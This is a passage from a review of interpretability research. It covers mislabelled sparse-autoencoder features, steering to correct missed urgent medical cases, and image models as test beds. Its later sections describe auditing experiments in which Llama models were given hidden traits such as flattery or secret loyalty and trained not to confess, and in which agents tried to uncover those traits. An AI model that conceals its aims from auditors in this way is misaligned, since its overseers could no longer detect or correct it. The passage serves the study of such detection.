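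Steering can make a wrong feature label look right, even though it is supposed to catch such errors. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) studied public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. One feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", because it tracked the token "coff". When the researchers turned the feature down, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A researcher who tested only prompts about drinks could easily have concluded that the label was right.

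Two other features had identical labels but different activity patterns and steering effects. The result also depended on steering strength. A tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at a strength of 2.

Ronge and colleagues also found features that behaved as labeled, including a coffee feature that worked in German and Japanese. They present the failures as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common wrong labels are. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety, and a label that passes a few steering tests can easily create that confidence.

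### From reading to correcting

Knowing what a model represents would be most useful if people could then correct its mistakes. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this with 400 medical cases, of which 144 needed urgent action. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144, although a linear probe on its activations separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Setting 20 SAE features associated with urgent cases to their typical level in correctly flagged cases corrected none of the 79 misses. Steering with a mean-difference vector at high strength corrected 19 of them but made the model miss 4 of the 65 cases it had flagged.

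Another model, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through a layer of labelled medical concepts. Switching off the concepts linked to the hazard corrected 17 of 85 missed cases, fewer than the 26 corrected by switching off random concepts. The corrections are therefore not evidence that the labelled concepts controlled the answer.

The study probably overstates the gap between the model's near-perfect internal knowledge and its poor answers. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it contained certain keywords, and a better word list raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%. The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. One physician wrote half of the cases, and 66% of those were urgent. The other half were real patient messages, of which only 6% were urgent. A probe that could only tell which half a case came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

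The SAE result is weak evidence too. Basu and colleagues trained the SAE on only about 63,000 tokens, and it used an average of 1,455 features per token, which is not very sparse. Editing random features also changed no answers, so the edits may have been too small to matter. The better-supported finding is that the strongest steering vector left three-quarters of the errors in place. The researchers suggest using the probe without steering, as a separate monitor that flags cases for human review.

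*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge interpretability by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. Image steering does well by this standard when the decision is how a picture should look. But a company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs evidence about behaviour it has not seen.

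### Pictures as a source of known answers

One defense of image research is that its results are easy to check. Researchers can outline an object, count objects, or measure which side of a picture is brighter, and then compare a method's results with the right answer. They can also see when a method fails, as in the experiments on Flux, where amplifying the features for "without" rarely removed the cat. A method that cannot find what causes an object to appear in an image is a poor candidate for finding what causes a model to have a hidden aim.

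Testing an interpretability method on image models is more informative when the method fails than when it succeeds. We can check what is in the picture, but the features inside the network are as uncertain as those in a language model. An image model also has no incentive to conceal the cat it draws. A method could pass every visual test because the evidence it needs is plentiful, then fail on a trait that is active in one conversation in ten thousand.

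Image models can provide harder tests than most researchers have used. For example, a model might draw men 56% of the time, a bias that can't be detected from a single picture. Finding it is more similar to finding a hidden trait than adding a smile is. For a harder test, researchers could train an image model to behave oddly only under a rare condition, then ask a second team to find the odd behavior without telling them what to look for.

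### Blind labels and matched baselines

Better experiments can limit selection bias. The DifFRACT test, for example, used a blinded annotator and let every method change the same number of features.

In the worked example, if such controls cut the harder judgement's false positive rate from 30% to 5%, the share of passing features that are real rises from 9.5% to 39%, even though the test still misses four in ten real features. Raising the sensitivity from 60% to 90% instead, with false positives still at 30%, increases the share to only 14%. Researchers who want to trust the features that pass should therefore try to reduce false positives first.

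Controls also tend to shrink a method's apparent advantage, as they did for DifFRACT and for SAEs in language models. Even with controls, a blind comparison can start from selected cases.

Controls such as blind annotation make evidence about visible traits more reliable, but they don't reveal hidden ones. Annotators can agree that a stop sign in an image is white, but they can't identify a lie from the text alone if it reads like an honest mistake.

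### Models with planted traits

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a hidden trait in a model, so that they know what it is but the investigator does not. This also guarantees that there is something to find. The monitorability tests of DiffusionGemma, by contrast, left out the one public dataset on misbehaviour because the model never misbehaved on it.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 traits, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. Some versions learned their trait from example conversations and others from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model with various tools and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the model's trait was right.

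The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which needed no access to activations. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text. Tools that did use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but they made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model, and a steering vector meant to make the models honest lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

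The activations may still have contained evidence of the traits. The SAE tool used only activations from 50 general prompts, so it could miss a trait that stays inactive until a particular subject comes up. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful clues that the agent ignored or could not separate from noise. But the results do show that success depends on how the model acquired the trait. A method that finds traits learned from documents may fail on the same traits learned from conversations, and nobody knows which kind of trait a naturally developed aim would resemble more.

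Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested behaviours that nobody had planted. They searched a model's responses for surprising behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave 26 out of 30 responses that misread what a short piece of code does. The code's parameters were called "max" and "min", and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error rate fell to 1 in 30.

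An AI agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. It saw the original conversation and, in some runs, could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations. One was an SAE, and the other two were models trained to describe activations in words. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests with planted traits, but none improved the predictions here for either of the two models studied or any of the three agents.

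The tools' output usually included both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but rarely connected them. The output of one of the tools that describe activations made the causal link explicit for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. An accurate list of what is active at a word can still omit what caused the answer.

This is a serious problem for the reply that planted traits can stand in for natural ones, but the origin of the behaviour isn't the only difference between the two experiments. Karvonen and colleagues asked the agent to predict the effect of an edit, while the earlier tests asked it to discover a trait. They also barred tools that change activations, because an agent allowed to intervene could have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. That rule excludes steering, so the result doesn't show whether steering would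 have revealed the causes. The behaviours were also all visible in the model's responses, so neither kind of test covers an aim that a model conceals on its own.
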